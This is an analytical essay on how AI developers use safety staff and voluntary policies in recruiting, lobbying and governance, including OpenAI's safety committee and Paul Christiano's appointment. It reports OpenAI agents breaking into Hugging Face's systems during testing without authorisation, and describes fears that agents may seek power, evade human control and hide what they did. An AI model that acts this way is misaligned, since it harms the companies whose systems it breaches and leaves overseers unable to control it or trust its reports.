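To isolate the effect of a safety reputation, an analyst would need data on the offers people turned down. They could then compare recruits who were offered similar pay and shares by two companies, or check whether more people accepted offers just after a respected researcher joined. Public profiles list job titles and dates, but not rejected offers or people's reasons for choosing an employer. The figures are good evidence that Anthropic has recruited very successfully, but weak evidence that its safety researchers are the reason.

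### When much of the field works in one place

Neither data set counts safety researchers separately, so any claim that Anthropic now employs most of the best ones is based on impressions. But several well-known people have moved there, including Leike, Vallone and Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

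Working at the same company lets researchers test ideas on unreleased models without negotiating access and discuss confidential results with each other. Good practices may also spread from one company to others. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set out how the company would manage growing risks, influenced OpenAI and DeepMind to create similar policies.

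But each researcher who leaves a university for a company is one fewer independent critic who could check its claims. The researcher takes on confidentiality duties and probably receives shares. Those who stay outside may also feel that their work counts for less. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes someone describing the feeling that research is "less relevant if you don't have model access". The article also describes the field as having largely moved away from traditional peer review, so more of the checking depends on informal criticism from other researchers.

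People who work together can come to share assumptions without noticing. Many safety researchers at Anthropic presumably think that a careful company should build frontier models because less careful ones will do so anyway. Bringing talented people together there could make everyone safer if they are right, but if they are wrong, many of the people best able to explain the mistake will have taken jobs that depend on it.

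Friendship also makes public criticism harder. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has said that many of its employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community", according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and co-founded Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. The 80,000 Hours review discloses these connections. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had directly influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but also found no mechanism to prevent this.

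The field is so small that people can withhold criticism without being asked to. A researcher who finds a flaw in an Anthropic safety report may know its authors, hope to work with them one day and rely on a funder with ties to the company. 80,000 Hours advises people who join a developer to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on its success, but this is harder when those friends are joining it too.

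## How safety staff are cited in debates over regulation

Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier developers need to know what the models can do, and most of the people who know work for the developers. Lawmakers may ask a company's safety researchers how to write a rule. They may also decide that a company with such researchers on staff doesn't need the rule, which is what critics of prominent hires worry about.

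### Why regulators rely on company experts

Few people have trained a frontier model, and governments struggle to match what companies pay those who have. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on technology law, describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and seek help from companies with a stake in the answer. It connects this to regulatory capture, which it defines in the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's words as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That definition is broad enough to include a company persuading a legislature to improve a bill. Most people who complain of capture mean, more narrowly, that a regulator has come to serve the industry at the public's expense.

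For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in US AI policy, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Companies' power to set the agenda came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and the management of information in nine. Seven experts brought up cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people they look up to. A famous safety researcher could have this effect without lobbying anyone. But the study collected opinions, so it doesn't show how often admiration for a researcher has changed a law.

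Companies also hold most of the evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs. OpenAI referred him to its own publications and to assessments by METR and Redwood Research, two respected outside research groups that had vouched for part of its account. Casar (2026) called this insufficient. The investigators had six days of supervised access, did not see all of the models' output, and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Casar still didn't know, and had no way to check, how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorisation or how the company had classified their risk before the tests.

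Senator Chuck Grassley and other lawmakers have said that AI workers' first-hand knowledge helps Congress understand the technology it is trying to regulate, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. However, confidentiality agreements tend to cover this knowledge.

The third reason is the revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and the agencies that oversee it. Christiano has moved in both directions and is now recused from OpenAI matters in government. Recusal deals with one person's conflict of interest, but not with colleagues who hope for a company job later or with assumptions an official picked up in an earlier one. Still, an agency that refused to hire anyone from a developer would have trouble finding staff who had tested an unreleased model.

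### A test for deflection

A company that wants lawmakers to drop or weaken a rule can use its safety work for this purpose more or less openly.

Companies appeal to their safety work in debates over regulation in three forms. In the strong form, a company cites its safety staff as a reason against a proposed rule. An executive might write that a bill is unnecessary because a world-famous researcher already decides which of the company's models are safe to release. In the middle form, the company cites its voluntary practices, such as a published safety policy or a promise to the White House. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety evaluations and benchmarks to steer regulators towards standards that the industry controls. In the weak form, the company doesn't say whether a rule is needed, but makes its safety staff visible to lawmakers and lets them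 infer that it is handling safety well.

Only the strong form openly relies on the researcher's reputation. A lobbyist may cite a voluntary policy that a researcher wrote, but the lobbyist could keep citing it after the researcher resigned. The weak form shouldn't count for much without other evidence, because it is almost impossible to disprove. A company that sends its best expert to the Senate to be helpful looks the same as one that hopes to charm the senators.

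A Senate forum in December 2023 shows how ambiguous the weak form can be. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) described his new team's work on persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. He outlined a framework that OpenAI was still writing, and presented the work as one way of meeting the company's voluntary commitments. He took no position on any law. A senator could have concluded either that OpenAI had the risks under control or that they were serious enough to need a law.

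### The letters on SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a better test because companies had to say whether they supported a specific bill. State senator Scott Wiener proposed it for models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of one version, developers would have had to set up governance programmes before training, then assess each model's risks, subject to outside audit, before using or releasing it. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a state division to oversee frontier models.

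OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon argued mainly that California was the wrong government to act. He wrote that frontier models affect national security and competition with China, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. A small part of the letter takes the middle form, where Kwon listed OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House and said they had reinforced its existing practices.

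Kwon didn't name any safety researchers or safety teams. He praised the expertise of federal agencies and warned that states would compete with them for "scarce talent". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. This is slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing rules on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But he didn't argue that the safety requirements were wrong, so he had no need to claim that OpenAI's staff made them unnecessary.

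He may also have had little to gain from mentioning the staff, since the superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that May.

Two days later, two other former employees used those resignations as an argument for the bill. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told California's leaders that they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and left because they no longer trusted it to do so. Their reasons for doubting the company included the loss of prominent safety researchers, security failures, and the early release of GPT-4 in India, which they said broke OpenAI's own safety procedures. In September, Saunders (2024) similarly told the US Senate that the superalignment team no longer existed and that a policy response was still needed despite OpenAI's promises to improve.

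Saunders and Kokotajlo also answered the middle form in their letter. They pointed out that developers had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments, so the bill would mainly require companies to show they were keeping them. A company that really does what a rule requires loses little by accepting the rule. A company could reply that a legal duty brings paperwork, lawsuits and officials who may interpret the same words differently. Those are real burdens, but Kwon's letter doesn't spell them out.

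Anthropic was friendlier to the bill but came closer to the strong form. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support SB 1047 only with amendments. It wanted to abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, partly because state agencies "lack firsthand experience developing frontier models". It also wanted developers to decide what went into their safety plans, so that the law could draw on their specialised knowledge. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred if a company published no plan, lied about its plan or failed to follow it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise, a company would mostly face liability after a catastrophe that a poor plan had helped cause.

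As evidence, Anthropic cited its own responsible scaling policy. Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, yet the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic concluded that the state might easily write the wrong rules. This is a fair point, and unusually candid for a lobbying letter. But someone could draw the opposite lesson, that a company whose leaders missed so many ambiguities would benefit from having an outsider read the plan before a launch.

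In its letter about the bill, Anthropic cited its own expertise as a reason against some of the bill's enforcement. It didn't cite its safety researchers or suggest that their presence made a law unnecessary. It also said private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. It removed the Frontier Model Division and limited enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred, but kept mandatory audits. On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter signed by Amodei that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Amodei also noted that nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about their safety plans, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could verify that companies followed them. His point counts against the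 middle form because it explains why a voluntary plan shouldn't satisfy a regulator.

Some opponents made the reverse accusation, calling SB 1047 a plot by the largest AI companies to capture regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

None of these company letters cites the company's famous safety researchers as a reason to reject SB 1047. Critics who claim that OpenAI or Anthropic made this argument would need evidence from elsewhere, perhaps from private meetings with legislators.

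### OpenAI's answer to five senators

The same summer, on 22 July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators sent Altman a letter with twelve questions about promises OpenAI had already made (US Senate 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research, stop enforcing agreements that kept former employees from criticising it, and let government agencies test its next model before release. They also asked whether independent experts would have a place in its governance.

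Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) describes the reply, which Kwon again signed. OpenAI said it would uphold the 20% pledge over several years and would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones. Kwon also cited the company's new safety and security committee. Altman added on social media that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model.

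The senators had asked about 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, but OpenAI answered that it had promised only 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, spread over several years. In a hypothetical case where it had secured 100 units by then and 400 units a year later, the pledge would cover 20 units in total, or 5% of the later figure. OpenAI also said that the pledge had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. Yet it had announced the pledge together with the superalignment team, whose members reportedly never received the promised share.

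The senators had also asked whether OpenAI could punish critics by excluding them from share sales. OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not answer the question.

This exchange fits the middle form. OpenAI answered doubts about its conduct with a pledge and a committee, and Bloomberg does not report the company arguing that its safety researchers made oversight unnecessary. The senators weren't proposing a rule, though, so OpenAI had no specific rule to deflect. Their questions about computing power and non-disparagement also suggest that, after the resignations, they wanted to know how OpenAI treated its safety staff, and that being told it employed such staff would not have satisfied them.

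### When companies and their staff ask for rules

In 2025 Anthropic backed SB 53, Wiener's next attempt at a California law. That August, however, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom in a letter about a patchwork of state rules and asked California to align its approach with national standards.

Employees have also signed public statements without waiting for their companies' policy departments. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". It is unclear from the total how many were safety researchers, but the signatures are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety-minded employees only ever lend legitimacy to their employers.

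By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to require common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting from the handful of companies at the frontier. Lehane quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence. Lehane then wrote that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough". Pachocki isn't mainly known as a safety researcher, but here a company is citing a respected scientist on its staff as a reason to regulate it, which is almost the exact opposite of the strong form.

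Lehane endorsed four more California bills, covering independent safety assessors, AI auditors, young people's use of companion chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities.

Critics can fairly ask how much a developer gives up by making these endorsements. SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). As enacted, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It does not require SB 1047's outside audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for a frontier developer. It is weaker than SB 1047 and fairly close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, except that it omits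 liability for catastrophes. A careless developer that already published a safety policy could also have endorsed SB 53 without giving up much, so the endorsement is only modest evidence of care.

Lehane endorsed the four bills after they had passed the legislature, when OpenAI was no longer bargaining over their contents. He named no federal bill. His article appeared a week after Casar's complaint about the Hugging Face records, when OpenAI had a strong reason to look cooperative.

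The companies can reasonably reply that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, is law. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy in 2026, but it can't repeal a statute. A statute also binds competitors that made no voluntary commitments. And Newsom's veto of SB 1047 showed that a bill can still fail after the legislature has passed it, so even a late endorsement can have some value.

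Anthropic can argue more credibly than OpenAI, Meta or Google that SB 1047's defeat showed only weaker bills were possible, because those three companies opposed the bill. OpenAI's change of position may still be sincere, since its own agents had given it new reasons to worry. Its decision on whether to support a specific federal bill with audits and serious penalties, before the final vote, will be much better evidence of its sincerity than a general call for regulation.

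### The White House accord

Much of the federal debate has happened in private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others met officials at the White House in August to discuss frontier rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish its framework so that Congress could see it while writing legislation. If a company in such a meeting cited its safety staff as a reason for lighter treatment, outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

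President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the public, voluntary accord of 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

In an accord signed with President Trump, AI companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to "empower an internal team" for the checking but names no researchers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief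 executive, praised the accord's controls, audits and reviews, saying they should give people more confidence in the technology, but he didn't mention anyone who would carry them out.

Safety teams are therefore part of what the companies offer in the accord. Trump's remark about self-policing turns that offer into an argument against new rules. Together, the accord and the remark amount to the middle form of the argument, made by a president. They come closer to the strong form than anything in the 2024 letters, because the voluntary practices now include an internal team. But the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and did not claim that having good people made a law unnecessary.

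How much authority the team has depends on what "empower" means. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The team's task is to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems, which does not give it the right to decide on a release.

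## Appointments announced while a company is under criticism

Under the White House accord, each company chooses the people who will check its controls. OpenAI made two prominent safety appointments in 2026, both while facing criticism over safety. In February it hired a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks from its models. In September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, put Paul Christiano on its board.

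A careful company that discovers a problem will look for someone to fix it, and it may discover the problem at the same time as its critics do, so the timing of an appointment doesn't prove the motive that critics tend to infer from it. The timing does make the hire weaker evidence of care. In the invented example from earlier, a famous hire justified raising an outsider's belief that the company was careful from 40% to 50%. Suppose public criticism gives careless companies another reason to hire, so that 80% of them do it instead of 60%, while the figure for careful companies stays at 90%. Out of 100 companies, 36 careful and 48 careless ones then make the hire, so the outsider's belief should rise only to 43%. If the criticism is well founded, the outsider should also have started below 40%.

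### The head of preparedness

OpenAI announced its preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, who described its plans to the Senate forum that December. The company later moved him to a job on AI reasoning, and other researchers in the department left soon afterwards, as Mint reported in February 2026. A senator who relied on Mądry's statement would not have known about these changes without following the company's staffing news.

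In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. Tang (2026) reports in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* that the base pay of up to $555,000 a year made headlines. Mint gives the figure as $550,000, plus equity. The new head would work to reduce harms including cyberattacks and damage to users' mental health. At the time, former employees were accusing OpenAI of doing too little about safety, and the company faced several lawsuits over teenage suicides. The job matched the criticism fairly closely, which is consistent with OpenAI trying either to fix the problem or to appear to be fixing it.

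Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro of Anthropic for the job. He called Scandinaro by far the best candidate he had met and wrote that he would "sleep better tonight". He also said that OpenAI would soon be working with extremely powerful models, and that he and Scandinaro would make the changes needed "across our entire company". Scandinaro, however, wrote the same day of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and of having little time to prevent it.

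Altman's remark about sleep was at least partly an attempt at reassurance. He knows far more about OpenAI's models than his readers do, and he told them that hiring Scandinaro had made him less worried. He didn't say what authority Scandinaro would have. According to Tang, the original listing made the head of preparedness responsible for ensuring that OpenAI develops and deploys its systems safely. Someone can have that responsibility without the power to stop an unsafe launch, so outsiders would need to see the role's decision rights before the appointment could reassure them.

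Scandinaro was also a different kind of hire from Christiano. His LinkedIn profile, as Mint summarised it, showed about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff. Before that he spent nearly three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, working on synthetic data for its Gemini models, and earlier he worked at companies including Palantir and Unity Technologies. Most people outside the industry had probably never heard of him. Much of the credibility he gave OpenAI must have come from Anthropic, which, according to Tang, made its name as the more safety-conscious developer.

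That reputation has commercial value. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Tang that Anthropic's work on guardrails had helped it win business customers. OpenAI might hope that some of those customers would notice that its new head of preparedness came from Anthropic. But he worked there for only nine months, which is little reason to extend Anthropic's reputation to a competitor. Customers would learn more by looking at what changed at OpenAI after he arrived.

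### Christiano's three roles

By September the criticism had become more serious. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems without the knowledge of the company's researchers (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on September 8 with a warning about the whole industry.

The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment the next day. He became a full member of the Foundation's board and joined its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that trains and sells the models. He kept his job as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

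The Foundation presented his record as a critic as a qualification. It called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. He had that standing well before 2026. On an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as the leading AI safety researcher, whom both companies and governments consulted about their safety plans. His appointment gave OpenAI an adviser whose opinion its competitors and regulators had also relied on.

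The observer's seat could be useful because the SSC depends on management to tell it what is happening, and an observer can at least hear what the company's directors hear. Nearly all the other Foundation directors, including Altman, also vote on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano don't, which may make it easier for them to support an expensive delay.

### What the committee can stop

The SSC began with much less power. When Kolter joined it in 2024, OpenAI described its job as "making recommendations" on critical safety and security decisions. Its members then included technical experts from the company and Altman, the chief executive, who therefore sat on the committee that advised on his own releases.

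The committee now has formal authority to require extra safety measures or halt a release, even when a model falls within the risk thresholds that would normally allow its release. OpenAI confirmed this in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, who reviewed the company's 2025 restructuring with Delaware's attorney general. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to this authority.

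The duty to give notice matters because of the worry, mentioned earlier, that OpenAI's leaders create constraints on paper and later get around them. They could still try to persuade the committee or keep information from it, but they couldn't quietly rewrite its powers without breaking a commitment to a state official who has lawyers to enforce it. For outsiders, this commitment is better evidence of how careful OpenAI is than any description of Christiano's character, because agreeing to it would be riskier for a careless company than for a careful one.

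However, a release is a late point to intervene. Christiano mainly fears that AI systems will take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors, which could happen entirely inside the company with models it never sells. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were undergoing tests at the time, so a veto over public releases would not have stopped them. The committee's power to require safety measures might extend to training and internal use, but that would help only if the committee heard about a dangerous experiment before it started. A handful of directors can't watch every experiment at a company of OpenAI's size.

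### What the government gave up

According to a footnote at the end of the Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself, in his role as a government adviser, from all OpenAI matters "as well as all model evaluations". He will therefore take no part in the government's evaluations of models from any developer, including Anthropic and Google.

This rule is sensible. If he had stepped aside only from work on OpenAI's models, he could have helped the government test a competitor's model while attending OpenAI board meetings, and the competitor could fairly have objected. But the Foundation says that evaluating frontier models, including their national security risks, was a large part of what he did at the center. He remains a government adviser but can no longer take part in that work.

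The center loses little from the appointment if it has several other people of Christiano's ability. If it has only one or two, the government is now noticeably worse at checking all the frontier developers, including those whose conduct Christiano now has no power over. The government also lost an expert it could ask about OpenAI in particular, just as lawmakers were struggling to get the company's records on the July break-in.

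If outsiders could see how the SSC used its power, I think one could argue persuasively that the exchange is still good for the public. An SSC member can vote to stop a model's release, while a government evaluator can report that the model is dangerous. But a director learns most things in confidence, and the public finds out only what OpenAI or the director is willing and allowed to disclose, whereas an evaluator's findings go to officials who work for the public.

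### Christiano's statement

Christiano published his own statement on the day of the announcement. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He said the figures were subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise or stable model. They imply that he expects the danger to grow, because a constant risk of 4% a year would add up to only about 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³). Reaching 15% requires roughly 6% in each of the second and third years.

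His argument starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of it within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. After that, each improvement in training would produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. Shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of new discoveries might slow this down. If they don't, he thinks the field could make more progress in algorithms in six months than it has since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, nearly a decade ago.

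The other half of the argument concerns reinforcement learning, which companies use to train AI agents. It rewards an agent for succeeding at a task and so pushes it to get as much reward as it can. Christiano worries that such agents could learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He considers the recent incidents public evidence that this is more than a theoretical possibility. If companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humans to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die".

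He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that, without waiting for a law, developers could strengthen their safeguards, slow development where necessary, share evidence about the risks and work towards common standards. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify, and they can check whether it takes these steps.

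His disclaimer of endorsement is harder to reconcile with the end of the statement, where he said he was encouraged that the SSC, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership were "taking these issues seriously". That is a favourable judgement of the people who run the company, and outsiders cannot verify it. It would have been strange for a new director to say nothing kind about his colleagues, but a reader who trusts Christiano will probably think somewhat better of them as a result, despite the disclaimer.

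### The headlines

Most people who heard about the appointment presumably read a headline or a short article. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* has a neutral headline, but the article described Christiano as a member of the boards of directors of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. That made him sound more powerful than he is, since he has no vote on the company's board.

Other outlets led with Christiano's warning. In Raj's headline, Christiano says that OpenAI is not doing enough, although he had criticised the whole industry and deliberately avoided singling out his new employer. Raj's article quotes that disclaimer, as does Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*. The word ‘kill’ in Mint's headline does not appear in Christiano's statement and comes from Coxon in the article. The headline also omits the condition that companies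 would first have to build superintelligence without solving alignment.

The French technology press drew opposite conclusions from Paul Christiano's appointment at OpenAI. Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI : un chercheur catastrophiste sur l'avenir de l'IA rejoint le conseil d'administration*, presented it as proof that OpenAI was beginning to take AI safety seriously. Christiano had asked people not to draw that inference from his joining. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called the appointment a very political signal, and not a reassuring one. In Italy, TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* said the appointment was valuable as a signal to the outside world because Christiano's technical expertise made his concerns hard to dismiss as alarmism.

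None of these six headlines mentions that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI. Headlines have little room for disclaimers, which are also unlikely to attract many readers, so a researcher who relies on one can expect many people never to see it.

The coverage is also evidence against the simplest explanation for the appointment, that OpenAI only wanted good publicity. A company with that aim could have chosen a director who would not warn on his first day that most people might die. Christiano could also resign and explain why, which would hurt OpenAI far more than his absence from the board did. A careless company has more reason to fear such a resignation than a careful one, so the appointment is better evidence of care than Scandinaro's was. It is still only moderate evidence, because frightening statements about AI can make a developer's products sound impressive, and Christiano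 criticized the industry as a whole.

### Whether the public trusts a company more

Headlines show how editors presented Christiano's appointment, but not whether readers trusted OpenAI more afterwards. An experiment could test this by randomly dividing people into three groups and giving all of them the same account of the July break-in. The second group would also read about the appointment, and the third would read about the appointment and his disclaimer. Everyone would then say how much they trusted OpenAI and whether they wanted a law to regulate it. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of reading about the appointment, and comparing the second and third would show how much of that effect the disclaimer removed.

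*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) describes a related experiment in medicine. Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or nobody as the funder. Doctors trusted rigorous trials more, but they rated company-funded trials lower even when those trials were rigorous. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with government funding.

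If people treat AI developers the same way, a researcher's reassurances will count for less once the researcher has a post at the company. The appointment would then reduce the value of the reputation that made the researcher worth appointing.

The comparison is loose. The doctors were trained to read trials and could see a description of the methods, while someone reading about OpenAI has neither advantage. They also answered questions about imaginary drugs, which may not match what they would prescribe to a patient. Funding a study is also different from appointing someone the audience already admires. The discount might not apply to most of what Christiano wrote, because his warnings were awkward for OpenAI and people often find a statement more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. It would apply more naturally to his remark about being encouraged by the leadership.

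### The reaction among safety researchers

Other safety researchers already knew Christiano's views and read his statement closely, so a headline was unlikely to mislead them, but they still disagreed about the appointment.

The sharpest objection came from a researcher who had also once been affiliated with OpenAI. This critic resigned from Constellation, a research centre where many AI safety researchers work, and argued that this was the reasonable response because Christiano's thinking had shaped the centre's strategy more than anyone else's. The critic believed that AI developers had captured much of the safety field over the past decade, that resisting this required people who would speak honestly about the companies, and that Christiano had in effect committed himself not to do so by joining OpenAI.

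The evidence does not fully support that last step. Christiano's first act as a director was to say that OpenAI and its competitors were not on track. But the critic could point out that he said nothing specific about OpenAI's failures, at a time when there was plenty to discuss. Researchers also disagreed about his tone. Some thought his new position had softened it, while others found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. Both could be true if his private estimate of the danger had risen a great deal.

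Christiano's defenders suggested a division of labour in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up part of their public voice, while others stay independent and speak freely. On this view, the field lost less than it might seem, because Christiano had already become much quieter in public after he joined the government. The arrangement depends on enough respected people remaining outside, which is difficult when so many in the field already work for developers. Someone else asked why a researcher should have to choose between influence and candour.

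Defenders also argued that Christiano could be trusted to leave and explain why if the committee proved powerless. Sceptics then asked about his departure from OpenAI in 2021. He confirmed that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism, and that he had not spoken about it publicly before. He disputed one account of what it legally required. He also said he held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and holds none now.

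He has no equity, so he lacks one of the usual reasons for a director to keep quiet. The agreement makes his past silence harder to interpret, because an outsider in 2022 could not have known whether he had no complaints about OpenAI or had promised not to voice them. At least one person who had raised the issue found his explanation reasonable.

### The first month

OpenAI shelved the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, later in September. To fairly credit Christiano, the new committee member, an outsider would need to know who proposed the delay, whether the SSC voted on it and whether management had already decided. If the committee overruled management, the delay is much better evidence that the committee has real power than Christiano's membership is. If management stopped the release on its own, the delay is evidence about management instead.

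## What influence researchers receive in return

A developer's safety staff exert most of their influence in private meetings, so credit for almost anything they do is hard to assign, as with the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. Forms of influence differ greatly in strength and in how easily an outsider can check them.

### From papers to vetoes

Publishing research is the weakest form of influence, since nobody at the company has to act on a paper. It is also the easiest to check, because anyone can read the paper and see whether the company reports using its methods on later models, though outsiders won't see research that the company kept private.

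An adviser can speak directly to the people who make a company's decisions. To tell whether the advice mattered, an outsider would need to know what the adviser recommended, what the company had planned beforehand and what it eventually did, but usually only what it did is public.

Researchers with their own staff and computing power don't have to persuade others before every experiment. Outsiders can estimate a team's size from its members' public profiles, but its computing power is harder to check unless the company publishes figures.

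Other researchers gain influence by writing rules. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, and some of his colleagues write the policy that sets which safeguards a model needs. A rule can settle many decisions its author never hears about, though the company can usually rewrite it. Outsiders can compare successive versions of a published rule and test whether a model follows it, but they will rarely learn who argued for which sentence.

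Decision rights are the strongest form of influence, at least on paper. Bylaws and agreements with regulators, like the one that covers OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, show who holds these rights but not whether they work in practice.

This ranking is rough. Someone who writes a rule that everyone follows may change more than a director whom the staff refuse to obey, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

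### A $30 million grant and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit doing mostly technical research. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) based the case for the grant more on the partnership with OpenAI than on the research the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Each side also expected to gain some standing from the other. Open Philanthropy hoped that involvement with a leading developer would raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk.

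Benjamin Ross Hoffman thought OpenAI had the better of the deal. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His premise has some support. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had significant other funding, and an account in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, says Altman invited Open Philanthropy to join without urgently needing its money. But OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed this larger grant. That makes it less likely that OpenAI set out to seek an endorsement, even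 if it received one.

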